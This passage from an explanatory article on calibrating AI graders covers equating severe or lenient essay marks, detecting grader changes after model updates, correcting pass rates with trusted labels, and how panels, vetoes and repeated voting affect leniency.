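Linear equating doubles the distance from the mean of each of the invented compressed marks of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which restores the trusted marks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In Sunkavalli's test, it reduced the typical error to 154 points, which was not clearly better than subtracting a constant. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of marks had a larger typical error, 178 points, because it fitted chance features of the anchor essays.

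Sunkavalli also tested how a correction changes pass/fail decisions, using the severe grader Nova Lite. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of the decisions were still wrong. Raising every mark passes more good essays but also some weak ones. With a lenient grader, the correction would lower every mark, which would fail more weak essays but also some good ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from the anonymous human marks used as the reference.

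The anchor essays should resemble the work the model will grade. The models' severity relative to human graders differed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations of the human marks between the Brazilian and English essays, so a correction based on one exam could make marks on another less accurate.

### Regrading after an update

Regrading old essays with a new version of an AI grader can reveal a change in leniency without any human marks. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes he studied at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

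A few essays are enough because comparing two versions' marks on the same essay removes differences in essay quality. The change in an essay's mark between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With 20 essays, the standard error of the average change is 11 to 23 points, so a shift of 71 or 133 points is easy to see. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

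Monitoring agreement with human marks is less efficient. With 20 essays, this method detected the 133-point shift between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 only 77% of the time, and it could not show whether 4.6 was stricter or more lenient.

Once the user knows that the grader has changed, a new correction can make old and new marks comparable. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced the 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 to almost zero on average, though any single correction could still be off by about 13 points either way.

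### Correcting a pass rate

Trusted labels can also correct the pass rate of a yes/no grader, because they reveal its true-pass rate T and false-pass rate F. The share of work that is actually good is then

$$g=\frac{\text{observed pass rate}-F}{T-F}.$$

Suppose a grader passes 96% of good work and 75% of bad work. If it passes 94% of a chatbot's answers, about 90% of the answers are good. If it passes 93%, the estimate drops to 86%. With a grader this lenient, a small error in the observed pass rate becomes almost five times as large in the estimate.

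*Beyond Consensus*, the Singapore study of feedback on Python programs, reduced this problem by combining 14 graders. It is unrelated to the Korean essay study of the same name. The researchers jointly estimated each grader's error rates and the share of valid feedback from each of the 14 models that wrote it. Human labels for some of the feedback kept the estimates from merely reproducing the graders' leniency.

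Without any human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Labelling that much feedback took about 200 hours of human work. Comparing 1.2 with the voting rule's 2.8 overstates the method's advantage. Each test used five of the six labelled models for calibration and left only one for measuring error, so 1.2 is an average of single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six.

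The method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the work. That may not hold for stronger models, whose mistakes are often more convincing. The correction also changes only the overall estimate, not the individual verdicts, so it can make a benchmark result more accurate but gives a model in training no better information about which of its answers were wrong.

### Panels and vetoes

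A panel of graders can't cancel a leniency its members share. *CARE* (2026) warns that combining many model graders can compound their biases in ways that fixes for individual graders don't correct.

In the Singapore experiment, the majority verdict's largest error was 14.8 points, much of it because about 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points, but the majority still caught only 19% of the invalid feedback.

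The researchers then rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 graders had rejected. This minority veto caught 31% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The gap between its pass rates for valid and invalid feedback is about 2.2 in log-odds, close to the gap of roughly 2.1 for individual graders. The veto therefore seems to have made the panel stricter without making it much better at recognising bad feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have caught it.

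Yet the veto estimated the overall share of valid feedback to within 2.8 points, because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, as it was on average here, a panel with these error rates wrongly fails about 4% of all the feedback and wrongly passes about 5%. If only half the feedback were valid, the same panel would still pass 82% of it. The four-vote threshold also came from the human labels, so a panel for another task would need its own labels.

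### Grading the same work again

Averaging several marks from one model for the same work reduces random variation but leaves the model's usual leniency or severity unchanged. Sunkavalli found that twelve models' essay marks were already fairly repeatable. A single mark was reliable enough by a common standard for nine of the models, and the other three needed two marks. Even the best model's average of three marks was less accurate than a second human rater on three of the four sets of English essays.

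A majority vote can make leniency worse, because it makes the grader's more common verdict even more common, whether or not it is correct. If a grader notices the fault in a bad chart 40% of the time, the majority of nine attempts will reject the chart only 27% of the time. If the grader notices the fault 60% of the time, the majority will reject the chart 73% of the time.

This could explain why Wu and colleagues found that repeated voting helped some strong graders but not most weaker ones. GPT-5.2 became moderately more accurate on edited charts, and Gemini 3 Pro improved on charts that AI had reproduced from an original. Most open-weight models gained little or became slightly worse.
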